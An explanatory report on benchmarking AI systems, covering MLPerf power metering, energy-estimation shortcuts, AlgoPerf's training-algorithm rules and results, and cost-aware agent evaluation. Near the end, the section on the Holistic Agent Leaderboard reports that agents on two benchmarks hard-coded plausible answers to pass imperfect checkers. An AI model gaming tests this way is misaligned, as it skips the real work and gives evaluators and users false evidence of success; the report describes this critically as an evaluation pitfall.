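MLPerf's power measurements favor liquid-cooled servers over air-cooled ones. The meter counts the power used by fans inside an air-cooled server, but not by the pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building that a liquid-cooled server relies on. If fans use 1,000 of a server's 10,000 watts, replacing them with liquid cooling improves its MLPerf result even if the pumps and chillers use just as much. Tschand and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a fair way to count cooling.

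They also reject the obvious correction of multiplying by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total power to the power its computers use. Reviewers can't easily verify an entrant's PUE, and an efficient building could make an inefficient computer look good. Leaving out the overhead is sensible when comparing computers, but anyone estimating an electricity bill has to add it back.

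The measurement includes pauses during the run, because the meter keeps averaging while the system waits for requests, but it excludes idle time before and after the run. In practice, that idle time can add a lot to the energy used per token. If the 10,000-watt server idles at 4,000 watts and is busy only half the day, it uses 0.7 joules per token over the whole day instead of 0.5.

Tschand and colleagues report that small sensors are often active less than 5% of the time. A device that draws 5 milliwatts for 2% of each second and 0.05 milliwatts for the rest uses 100 microjoules while active and 49 on standby. The benchmark would report only the 100 microjoules, so a manufacturer that relied on it would overestimate battery life by about half.

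### What the measurements show

Tschand and colleagues analyzed 1,841 results collected from 60 systems over several years. Edge devices accounted for 792 results, data centers for 590, tiny devices for 447 and training for only 12.

Energy efficiency rose in all three inference categories, though by very different amounts:

| Category | Gain in energy efficiency since the first results |
|---|---|
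| Data center | More than 100 times for the language models GPT-J and Llama 2, in about a year |
| Edge | Up to 4 times for BERT (language) and RNN-T (speech), about 1.5 times for ResNet |
| Tiny | More than 1,000 times for ResNet, 79 to 596 times for the other three models |

Progress on edge and tiny devices had leveled off over the last three versions. The paper attributes the hundredfold gains on language models to intense commercial interest. Commercial interest is surely part of the cause, but the gains seem too large to come from better engineering alone. In one of the paper's case studies, which MLPerf has not verified, successive versions of a chip running the same software became about four times as efficient. The first language-model entries were probably weak, and later ones probably came from much better systems.

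Software made a smaller but more dependable contribution. When the same hardware appeared in two consecutive data-center rounds, efficiency improved in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18%. One edge system became 28% more efficient over four rounds while losing less than 1% of its speed, so a test of speed alone would have shown it getting slightly worse.

In the training results, using 64 times as many accelerators to fine-tune Llama 2 70B cut the training time by 93% but increased energy use by a factor of 3.8. A company that needs the model within minutes may accept the extra energy use, but one that can wait overnight would do better with the smaller system.

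### The energy cost of stricter accuracy

Some MLPerf Inference tests come in two versions, which require 99% and 99.9% of the reference model's score. For BERT, which answers questions about a text, data-center systems used on average twice as much energy per answer at the stricter target, to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Most of this extra energy is due to the number format. Entrants met the 99% target with 8-bit integers, which are not precise enough for 99.9%. For the stricter target they needed 16-bit numbers until version 3.1, when new hardware supported an 8-bit floating-point format, which covers a wider range of values. Efficiency at 99.9% then rose from about 50% of the level at 99% to about 85%, so the extra energy fell from about 100% to about 18%. The extra energy needed for higher accuracy therefore depends on the hardware generation, and a buyer can't rely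 on a figure from older chips.

### Few entrants measure power

Power measurement is optional in MLPerf Inference, and most entrants skip it. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports two power submissions in the September 2025 round. Lenovo measured a data-center system, and GATEOverflow measured an edge system. Neither sells its own AI accelerators, so the round gave buyers little basis for comparing the major chip makers' energy use.

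It is unclear whether participation recovered in 2026, but that year's newer benchmarks don't suggest a return to metering. NVIDIA's best-known efficiency claim from MLPerf Endpoints uses provisioned power. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London that tracks energy efficiency for agents on a wide range of chips and counts the time the agents spend waiting for tools. Energy measurement is planned but not yet included, so the current efficiency figures presumably rely on estimates.

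Measuring power takes equipment and time, and a poor result could embarrass the vendor. The systems with published measurements may therefore be more efficient than average. The largest systems have no published measurements. Tschand and colleagues estimate that the biggest training entries draw around 10 megawatts, 20 times as much as any cluster with submitted power readings.

### Metering generative models

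The energy a language model uses per answer depends heavily on how many requests the machine handles together. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), the user chooses a model, a set of requests and a range of configurations, which can differ in settings such as GPU type and maximum batch size. The benchmark runs each configuration and records its time and energy. The user then gives a latency target, and the benchmark recommends the configuration that meets it with the least energy.

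Suppose the results for one model are:

| Maximum batch | Time per token | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 ms | 2.0 J |
| 64 | 40 ms | 0.6 J |
| 256 | 90 ms | 0.4 J |

With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, the best choice is a batch of 64. Tightening the limit to 30 milliseconds would more than triple the energy. A single figure for the model's energy use would not show this difference.

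The benchmark measures energy with Zeus, a software library that reads sensors built into the chips. This is far easier than installing a meter, but Tschand and colleagues list Zeus among the methods that don't account for the whole system.

The AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face and several partners launched in 2025, also measures GPU energy. It runs each model on 1,000 requests per task, using the same type of NVIDIA GPU, and awards one to five stars. The stars are easy to understand and the common hardware makes models comparable, but the rating doesn't measure answer quality, so a five-star model could still be a poor choice if users have to repeat their requests.

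Google instead measured its own service in operation. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, for the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant. That figure includes the accelerators, their host machines, idle machines kept ready for more traffic, and the data center's overhead. It is the broadest of these measurements and probably the closest to the electricity an answer actually uses.

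But the figure is a median, so half of the prompts use more, and some may use far more. If 90 prompts out of 100 used 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten used 5, the average would be about 0.72, three times the median. Google's total consumption depends on the average. The figure also does not come from a fixed workload. Google reports that the energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year and credits this partly to software efficiency, but changes in what people ask or in which model answers could also move the median.

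### How the boundary changes the answer

The methods include different equipment:

| Method | Accelerators | Host machine | Idle spare machines | Building's cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Power | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ML.ENERGY | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Energy Score | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The server from the start of this section shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose its accelerators draw 6,000 of its 10,000 watts. The operator keeps one spare server, idling at 4,000 watts, for every four busy ones, and cooling and power distribution add 20%.

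| What counts | Power per busy server | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 6,000 W | 0.30 J |
| Whole server | 10,000 W | 0.50 J |
| With a share of the idle servers | 11,000 W | 0.55 J |
| With cooling and power distribution | 13,200 W | 0.66 J |

All four figures are correct, but the last is 2.2 times the first. Google's figures show a similar gap. In a blog post about the study, the company put the median prompt at 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the active accelerators, compared with 0.24 for the full count.

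Comparing models' efficiency using measurements from different methods can therefore be misleading. In the MLPerf Power data, Llama 2 70B used 111.4 joules per answer, or about 0.03 watt-hours. Google's figure for Gemini is almost eight times as high, but it includes more equipment, and its users' prompts and answers may be much longer than the benchmark's.

### Chip ratings against metered power

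People without a meter often estimate power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's thermal design power (TDP), the heat that its cooling must be able to remove. Tschand and colleagues warn that TDP and power-supply ratings often "grossly overestimate actual power consumption", because these ratings describe limits and include safety margins.

The Llama 2 fine-tuning results allow a rough test of estimating energy by multiplying accelerator-hours by a fixed power rating. The larger run used 64 times as many accelerators for 7% of the original time, or about 4.5 times as many accelerator-hours. The estimate would therefore be 4.5 times the energy, but the measured increase was 3.8 times. Average power per accelerator must have fallen by about 15%, probably because the chips spent more time waiting for data from one another. An error of that size is acceptable in a budget but too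 large for ranking two similar systems.

Power ratings can also make a lightly loaded machine look less efficient than it is. NVIDIA's Kimi K3 comparison used provisioned power, which may have had this effect on GB300.

### Operation counts against speed and energy

Another common estimate counts the arithmetic operations a model needs, which requires no hardware. In the first round of MLPerf Inference, one object-detection model needed 175 times as many operations as another but ran only 50 to 60 times slower, so operation counts would have overstated the speed difference about threefold. Small models often leave much of a chip idle, so they run slower than their operation counts imply.

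The MLPerf Power data allow the same test for energy. The counts are multiply-accumulate operations, each a multiplication followed by an addition:

| Comparison | Ratio of operations | Ratio of measured energy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B and GPT-J, per answer | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generation) and RetinaNet (object detection), per image | 673 | 1,082 |
| DLRM-v2 (recommendation) and ResNet, per sample | 1.06 | 2.3 |

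The estimate is very accurate for the two language models, about 38% too low for the image models, and less than half the measured value for the recommendation model. Tschand and colleagues explain that recommendation models spend a larger share of their energy on moving data, which an operation count doesn't include. The number of weights would have been a worse basis for estimating the language models' energy use, since Llama 2 has 11.7 times as many weights as GPT-J.

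Dehghani and colleagues showed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) that weights, operations and speed can rank the same models in different orders. A model that uses the same layer repeatedly has few weights but does as much computation as one with a separate layer for each step. Mixture-of-experts models have many weights but do little computation relative to their size, because they use only some of those weights for each input.

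DeepSeek-R1 has more weights than Llama 3.1 405B but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about an eleventh as many operations. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, NVIDIA's offline throughput on 72 GB200 processors was 31 times higher for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the gap that the operation count doesn't explain probably comes from the two tests' different prompts, because the system has to process the input but the result counts only output tokens.

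### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Chip buyers often compare FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform each second, but a language model's speed can depend almost entirely on how fast the chip reads memory. For example, if a chip reads 4 terabytes a second and performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, then to write one token for one user with a model of 40 billion one-byte weights, the chip must read every weight, which takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes 0.04 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's memory speed would nearly halve the total time, while doubling its FLOP/s would barely change it. Larger batches shift the balance toward arithmetic, but long conversations add more data to read.

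*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison of AI chips. Li, who works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published it on 9 November. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives NVIDIA's GB300 about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 for agentic work, although it has only 2.5 times the FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

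A tenfold disagreement also affects energy estimates. If a GB300 drew twice as much power as an H100, the FLOP/s ratio would imply that it used 20% less energy per token, while the index would imply 92% less.

The choice of measure also changes estimates of how fast the industry is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that agentic capacity grew 4.6 times while computing capacity, in FLOP/s, grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI separately found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1 times a year. The periods may differ, but growth in memory bandwidth alone seems much closer to Li's figure for agentic capacity than growth in FLOP/s does.

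The index is a model of performance, so measured results are a useful check. It gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 linked processors about 1.9 times the capacity of the closely related B300 in a group of eight. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, the best offline results for DeepSeek-R1 on the two systems were within about 12% of each other per processor. Under the interactive limits, the GB300 was 5.6 times as fast. The index's 1.9 is a plausible middle value, but it would be inaccurate for a company that runs only overnight jobs or only very fast services.

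### When an estimate is good enough

An estimate is good enough when its likely error is too small to change the decision. ResNet used 8.7 millijoules per image and Llama 2 used 111.4 joules per answer, a ratio of almost 13,000. Someone deciding whether a simple classifier could replace a language model doesn't need metered measurements, since a threefold error would still leave a ratio of more than 4,000.

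Chip and power-supply ratings are useful for planning the electrical supply, where maximum power matters more than the average. Estimates of the electricity bill based on these ratings will usually be too high, but if they also leave out cooling and idle machines, the errors may partly cancel.

Sensors in the chips are usually adequate for tuning one model on one machine. They don't measure the host's power, but the host is the same in every test. They are less suitable for choosing between machines with different hosts, networks or cooling.

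A buyer comparing two systems whose energy use appears to differ by less than a factor of two needs metered results for both, taken with the same model, load, accuracy target and measurement boundary. Published results rarely include such a pair, so a large buyer should ask both vendors for a trial and meter each machine.

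## Training algorithms compared on identical hardware

AlgoPerf, an MLCommons benchmark, compares training algorithms on the same hardware, models and data, so any difference in training time should come from the algorithm. MLCommons also runs MLPerf, whose closed division compares machines while keeping the training method nearly constant.

Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argued in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that nobody could reliably tell which algorithm was best. Researchers had proposed well over a hundred, and most practitioners ignored nearly all of them. The main evidence for a new method usually comes from the paper that introduces it, in which its developers also choose and tune the methods they compare it with.

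Most of these methods are optimizers, which adjust a model's weights. AdamW, a very common optimizer, sets the size of the change separately for each weight. In AlgoPerf, the optimizer is only part of the training algorithm, which also includes the learning-rate schedule and the procedure for choosing hyperparameters.

### The rules

The first version had eight workloads: two in image classification, two in speech recognition, and one each in ad-click prediction, MRI reconstruction, molecular property prediction, and translation. Every scored run used a machine with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Entrants could give each workload its own batch size, because algorithms need different amounts of memory, but nothing else could be specific to a workload. The rules also forbade faster low-level GPU code, which would speed up any algorithm.

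Like MLPerf Training, AlgoPerf measures the time an algorithm takes to reach a quality target. If an algorithm misses the target within the time limit, its time counts as infinite. To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings of each of four standard algorithms, reran the best setting 20 times and used the median result. Entrants get far fewer tries, so the targets are demanding.

Dahl and colleagues rejected counting training steps because entrants can redefine what a step is. The choice between counting steps and measuring time matters a lot for algorithms with slow steps. In their trials, an optimizer called SAM scored 0.73 out of 1 by steps but 0.12 by time.

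### How the rulesets charge for tuning

AlgoPerf has two rulesets, each with its own leaderboard.

- Under external tuning, the entrant supplies one range or list of hyperparameter settings for all workloads. The organizers try a fixed number of settings on each workload, and only the fastest counts. The original design allowed 20 trials, but the first competition cut this to five to save computation.
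- Under self-tuning, each run gets no outside help. The algorithm can use the same settings everywhere or adjust them as it goes, but any time it spends searching counts. The first competition allowed three times the external time budget.

In both rulesets, the organizers repeated the process five times with different random seeds and used the median, so an algorithm had to reach the target at least three times out of five.

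External tuning limits the search to five trials and counts only the time of the best one, while self-tuning counts the time of the whole search. One self-tuning entry tried three settings in sequence and took almost twice as long on average as the baseline.

Neither ruleset counts work done before submission, so a wealthy company can spend heavily on finding good default settings. Dahl and colleagues allow this because the same defaults must work on every workload and might therefore work on new ones.

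### Held-out variants

Small changes to a model can reverse a comparison. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW and with Nesterov, an older momentum method. Nesterov had the lower error, 3.8% against 4.1% for AdamW. They then changed how far one part of the network moves across the image at each step, and Nesterov's error rose to 7.3% while AdamW's barely changed. Adding a learning-rate warm-up brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8%.

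The organizers designed three variants of each workload to discourage algorithms that work only on the published models. After entrants submitted their final code, the organizers drew one variant at random for each data set. An algorithm that failed on a variant also lost credit for the original workload.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, found that ignoring the variants would have changed the first competition's rankings only by swapping two lower-placed external-tuning entries. They recommended dropping the variants to save work, but acknowledged that the variants may have deterred overfitting, which a comparison of final scores can't detect.

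### Performance profiles

An average speedup says little about how often an algorithm fails. AlgoPerf instead uses performance profiles. For each workload, the organizers divide an algorithm's time by the fastest time any entrant achieved. The performance profile is the share of workloads on which that ratio is no greater than a given value, plotted for values from 1 to 4. The score is the area under this curve, divided by 3 so that the maximum is 1. This is the same as giving each workload a score and taking the average:

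workload score = (4 − ratio) ÷ 3

A workload scores zero if the algorithm misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest. Here is an example with three algorithms:

| | Image classifier | Speech recognizer | Translator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 hours | 10 hours | Missed | 0.67 |
| Algorithm B | 15 hours | 12 hours | 20 hours | 0.81 |
| Algorithm C | 20 hours | 45 hours | 10 hours | 0.56 |

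B's ratios are 1.5, 1.2 and 2, so its workload scores are 0.83, 0.93 and 0.67. C gets nothing for speech because its ratio is 4.5. These are points on the three profiles:

| Ratio to the fastest time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Up to 1.5 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Up to 2 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Up to 4 | 67% | 100% | 67% |

B wins because it is never very slow, though it is not the fastest on any workload. This ranking suits someone choosing an algorithm for an unfamiliar problem, but a company that trains only image classifiers would do better with A.

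Scores also depend on which other algorithms are entered. If C withdrew, B would have the fastest translation time and its score would rise to 0.92, although B hadn't changed. Scores from different rounds are therefore not comparable, and Dahl and colleagues recommend publishing the raw times as well.

### The first competition

Ten teams submitted 18 entries, and the organizers could score 15 of them. Scoring took more than 4,000 training runs and about 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machines, or roughly 394,000 GPU-hours. MLCommons credits Google with providing the computing resources.

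| Ruleset | Winner | Score | Baseline's score | Average time saved against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External tuning | Distributed Shampoo | 0.78 | 0.57 | 28% |
| Self-tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.85 | 0.82 | 8% |

Distributed Shampoo accounts for how the weights in a layer affect one another, instead of scaling each one separately. This requires more calculation but still saved time overall. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the weights during training, so it doesn't need a preset schedule for lowering the learning rate. Both baselines used NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW.

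The scores understate how close the external-tuning contest was. Another version of Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.71 and saved 27% of the baseline's time, almost as much as the winner. It lost all credit for the molecule workload because it took about five times as long on that workload's variant as the fastest entry, CASPR Adaptive. With credit for its time on the original workload, it would have scored about 0.77. Kasimbeg and colleagues show that it would have come first without the molecule workload.

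CASPR Adaptive ranked third by average time saved, at 24%, but eighth by score. It received credit for only four of the eight workloads. The average does not show this because it counts a missed target as one reached at the deadline.

No entry reached every target. Only Generalized Adam reliably reached the ResNet-50 target, which was the hardest. Distributed Shampoo, the baseline and one other entry each reached it in one or two of five repetitions. Across all workloads and variants, external-tuning entries missed the target in 21% of cases and self-tuning entries in 37%.

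On the seven workloads that both winners trained successfully, Distributed Shampoo took 24% less time than the self-tuned Schedule-Free AdamW, but it had five trials for each result. If five machines run those trials at once until the first one finishes, Distributed Shampoo uses about 3.8 times as many machine-hours. The extra compute could be worthwhile for a model that a company retrains every week with the same settings, but it is a lot for a single run.

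### The 2026 leaderboard

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 self-tuning entries in a revised benchmark, which adds a language model as a ninth workload and uses four newer A100 GPUs. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, but entries reached the workload's target in only 56 of the 117 entry-workload combinations, and none reached the ResNet-50 target.

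The table shows six of the entries. PyTorch and JAX are the two software frameworks that entrants could use.

| Entry | Rank | Score | Targets reached, out of 9 | Rank if targets were 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, PyTorch | 1 | 0.57 | 6 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW, PyTorch | 2 | 0.52 | 6 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2, JAX | 5 | 0.44 | 5 | 1 |
| Muon, PyTorch | 6 | 0.42 | 4 | 4 |
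| Muon, JAX | 10 | 0.28 | 3 | 9 |
| AdEMAMix, PyTorch | 12 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |

The second-placed entry shows that an algorithm's name may not describe what was tested. The entry was based on AdEMAMix, which extends AdamW with a second, much longer memory of past corrections. It phased in that memory over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the memory was never meaningfully active. The one entry that did use the longer memory came 12th.

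The rankings also depend heavily on the exact targets. With targets 10% easier, AdEMAMix would have come second instead of 12th. However, the same 10% change shortens training much more on some tasks than on others. The NAdamW baseline reached the easier target in about 5% of the original time on ad clicks, but still needed about 75% on the language model.

Identical hardware doesn't guarantee equally fast software. In 2026, a training step of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 on ResNet-50 took about 2.4 times as long in PyTorch as in JAX with the same batch size. On one speech workload, PyTorch was more than five times as fast. In the first competition, the organizers had reduced most speed gaps between the two frameworks to within 12%. Gaps as large as those in 2026 can determine whether an algorithm reaches a target in time, so I would not read the difference between ranks 1 and 5 as a difference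 between algorithms.

Both entries use the same algorithm. Kasimbeg and colleagues conceded in their 2025 analysis that a contest can measure only specific implementations, not the ideas behind them.

The overall score can also mislead people who train only one kind of model. The winning entry missed the language-model target, while AdEMAMix, which placed 12th, reached it in 27% of the time budget, tied for fastest. A company that trains only language models would do better to start with the results for that workload.

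### How the tuning budget can reverse a comparison

Suppose algorithm X scores 80% with any reasonable setting. Algorithm Y scores 90% with one setting in ten and 70% with the rest. If a researcher tries n random settings of Y and keeps the best, the chance of missing every good one is 0.9ⁿ, so the expected best score is:

expected best score of Y = 90 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ

| Trials | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
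| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 5 | 80% | 78% |
| 20 | 80% | 88% |

If training algorithm X is better with five trials and Y is better with 20, but a paper reports only Y's best score and not the number of trials, readers can't tell which result to expect.

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers publish this whole curve. When they applied the method to earlier work, they found one comparison that had given the baselines too small a budget. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues showed that the original estimator is biased and tends to underestimate the curve. They criticized the calculation more than the idea of publishing the curve, and offered an unbiased alternative.

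Results depend on the range of settings searched as well as the number of trials. Dahl and colleagues gave AdamW 20 simulated trials from a narrow range and 20 from a broad one that contained it. The median error on ResNet-50 was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. In another test, NAdamW's advantage over AdamW depended on whether the momentum setting was tuned. NAdamW scored 0.85 and AdamW 0.60 when it was tuned for both, but both scored 0.60 when it was fixed.

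In the 2026 AlgoPerf paper, Kasimbeg and colleagues tested four algorithms with 100 settings each. Muon, which reshapes each layer's update so that no single direction dominates, performed best when they chose settings separately for each workload. NAdamW was slightly ahead when they used one setting for all nine workloads. DiLoCo, which came last on the leaderboard, did best with five trials or fewer.

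DiLoCo's advantage may come largely from its narrower hyperparameter search ranges, since a search that starts close to good settings needs fewer trials. The highest learning rate in DiLoCo's range was about three times the lowest, compared with 500 times for NAdamW.

### Optimizers for larger language models

Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether weak tuning explains the speedups of 1.4 to 2 times that earlier papers reported over AdamW. They compared ten optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuned each one carefully, and judged the results at the end of training. Optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon, trained the smallest models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW but the largest only 1.1 times as fast.

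The results suggest that careful tuning of AdamW removes much of the reported advantage, and that what remains shrinks as models grow. The shrinking is more worrying for anyone who tests an optimizer on a small model before an expensive run. Extending the trend far beyond 1.2 billion weights would be risky, but the trend gives no reason to expect a 1.4-fold gain on a model hundreds of times larger.

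Optimizers may need different settings for a fair comparison. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a comparison is unfair if only the new optimizer gets extensive tuning, or if the new optimizer has to use AdamW's settings. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) avoids both problems by tuning AdamW, Lion and Sophia separately for each model design.

### Other machines and longer runs

An algorithm's speed depends partly on the machine. Dahl and colleagues found that their version of the optimizer Adafactor took 10 to 20% longer per step than AdamW on several workloads on GPUs, which made it miss some targets. The gap was much smaller on Google's TPUs. Memory also matters because it limits the batch size, and the best algorithm may change with the batch size.

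On three of the original workloads, the GPUs often sat idle while the machine prepared the next batch of data. An algorithm that needs more computation per step can use that idle time and add little to the total running time, but it would lose this advantage on a machine that prepares data faster. Dahl and colleagues consider such workloads undesirable and said they hoped to remove the bottlenecks.

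AlgoPerf's language-model test allows a self-tuning entry about 13 hours on four GPUs, far less compute than a commercial pretraining run uses. Dahl and colleagues believe their results are relevant at a variety of scales, but acknowledge that measuring much larger and smaller systems directly would be better, and suggest that later versions could have several "weight classes" of hardware. Until then, a company planning a large run can use AlgoPerf to choose two or three candidate algorithms, then compare them on its own machines at several model sizes, giving each algorithm the same tuning budget.

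## Task scores compared at equal cost

A larger tuning budget can change which training algorithm looks best, and a larger budget for running finished models can change which model looks best. A system can try a task several times and either keep an answer that passes a test or take a majority vote. It can also reason for longer before answering or pass the task to a larger model. Each of these methods costs money, so a task score depends partly on how much the developers spent to get it.

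### Three attempts at a 40% success rate

Suppose a system solves 40% of tasks at the first attempt, its attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognizes every correct answer. The system stops when it succeeds or when it has made n attempts:

success rate = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

expected attempts = (1 − 0.6ⁿ) ÷ 0.4

With a limit of three, the success rate is 1 − 0.216 = 78.4%. The system always makes a first attempt, needs a second 60% of the time and a third 36% of the time, so it makes 1.96 attempts on average. The cost per task is the average amount spent on each task, including failed attempts. If an attempt costs $0.10 and checking is free, the results are:

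| Attempt limit | Success rate | Expected attempts | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 | $0.10 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 1.96 | $0.20 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 2.31 | $0.23 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 2.48 | $0.25 |

The same system can therefore score 40% or 99%, depending on the attempt limit. The cost per solved task (cost per task divided by success rate) is $0.25 in every row.

With three attempts, the cheaper system solves 78.4% of tasks for $0.20, while a rival that makes one attempt solves 70% for $0.30. A leaderboard of single attempts would still make the rival look much better. With two attempts, the rival reaches 91% for $0.39, while the cheaper system reaches 92.2% for $0.23 with five.

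### When attempts fail together

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model often repeats its mistake when it retries a problem. Suppose the 40% average comes from two equally common kinds of task, which the system solves 70% and 10% of the time. Three attempts raise those rates to 97.3% and 27.1%, for an average of only 62.2%. The system also makes slightly more attempts, 2.05 on average, because it keeps retrying the hard tasks. A solved task now costs $0.33. In the extreme case, where the system always solves 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, retries more than double the cost and add nothing to the score.

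AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, had an accuracy of over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, according to figures that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite in *AI Agents That Matter*. If the attempts had been independent and the problems equally hard, about 2,200 attempts would have been enough to reach 30%. The actual gain took far more attempts, and therefore cost far more, than this calculation predicts.

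### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose the attempts are independent again, but the checker also accepts a fifth of wrong answers. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of producing a correct answer, a 12% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, and a 48% chance of failing the check. After up to three attempts:

- 68.4% of tasks have a correct answer
- 20.5% have a wrong answer that the checker accepted
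- 11.1% have no accepted answer

Further attempts can't raise the share of correct answers above 77%, because the system stops whenever a wrong answer passes its tests. If the benchmark grades the answers with the same faulty tests, the score will be 89% instead of 68%. A checker can also reject correct answers, which wastes attempts.

Software tests are cheap to run, but many tasks have no automatic checker. If a lawyer has to read each draft, the lawyer's time may cost far more than running the model.

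Majority voting needs no checker, but each vote requires a separate run of the system. On yes-or-no questions, taking the majority of three independent votes raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8% at three times the cost of a single vote. If accuracy starts at 40%, voting lowers it to 35.2%, because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Simple baselines against complex agents

The argument for comparing agents at equal cost comes largely from *AI Agents That Matter*. Kapoor and colleagues reran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents, called LDB, LATS and Reflexion, test the code they write and then debug it, explore alternatives or reflect on what went wrong. The researchers compared them with three much simpler methods:

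- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times, until its code passes the example tests that come with the problem.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones if the tests fail.

Warming was about as accurate as the best complex agent, with no significant difference over five runs. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than a cheaper version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, and cost less than half as much.

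Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its new agent with any of these baselines. Researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that simple retries could also produce. HumanEval's problems are easy and come with tests, so the experiment doesn't show that planning and reflection are useless. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may help on harder programming tasks. But even scientists who don't care about cost need a cost limit, because without one a comparison can't show whether a higher score comes from a better idea or a larger budget.

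They recommend plotting accuracy and cost as a Pareto frontier. Their frontier also includes mixtures of agents. If one agent scores 50% for $0.10 and another scores 70% for $0.50, sending half the tasks to each gives 60% for $0.30. An agent that scores 58% for $0.30 is therefore below the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both more accurate and cheaper.

Agents can also have one-time costs, such as searching for better prompts. Kapoor and colleagues searched automatically for cheaper prompts on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The prompts they found cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. It took 1,350 tasks for the savings to cover the cost of the search, so the search would be worthwhile for a busy service but not for a project with a few hundred questions.

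### Evaluating a model and choosing a product

A researcher who wants to know whether a new design works should hold computation constant and ignore prices, which change over time and favor large companies. A company choosing a product should use the actual price. Kapoor and colleagues warn against replacing the price with a technical measure such as the number of weights a model uses for each token. A Mistral chart using that measure made its Mixtral 8x7B model appear to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but Mixtral cost twice as much at one cloud provider in June 2024.

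Cost also depends on how people use the system. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, gives the model a whole book and asks all the questions at once. Retrieving only the relevant passages costs half as much there as reading the whole book, with roughly equal accuracy. But users normally ask one question at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues found that retrieval then costs less than a twentieth as much as reading the whole book. Prefix caching would probably narrow that gap today, but a company building a chatbot for readers would still get the wrong cost from the benchmark.

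### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument on a larger scale, with 21,730 agent runs that used nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover programming, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. HAL's software runs each agent in a standard way and records its token use, its cost and every action it takes. The researchers also varied the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control program around a model.

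The most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier in seven, but its input tokens cost less than a hundredth of the price of those for Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model. A model that cheap can reach the frontier with a low score, so being on the frontier doesn't mean it is accurate enough for the task.

The scaffold can affect cost more than accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, which tests website use, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

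In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 cases include ties. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current models, but it is a reason to test reasoning settings.

The logs also show that agents on two of the benchmarks exploited imperfect checkers by hard-coding plausible answers to pass the tests. Such an agent may look both accurate and cheap to run because it skips the work.

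Failures can also differ greatly in cost. An agent that declines to book a flight and one that books it with the wrong credit card both score zero, but the second could cost the customer hundreds of dollars. HAL's cost figures cover only the model's tokens, so a company should add the expected cost of mistakes to them.

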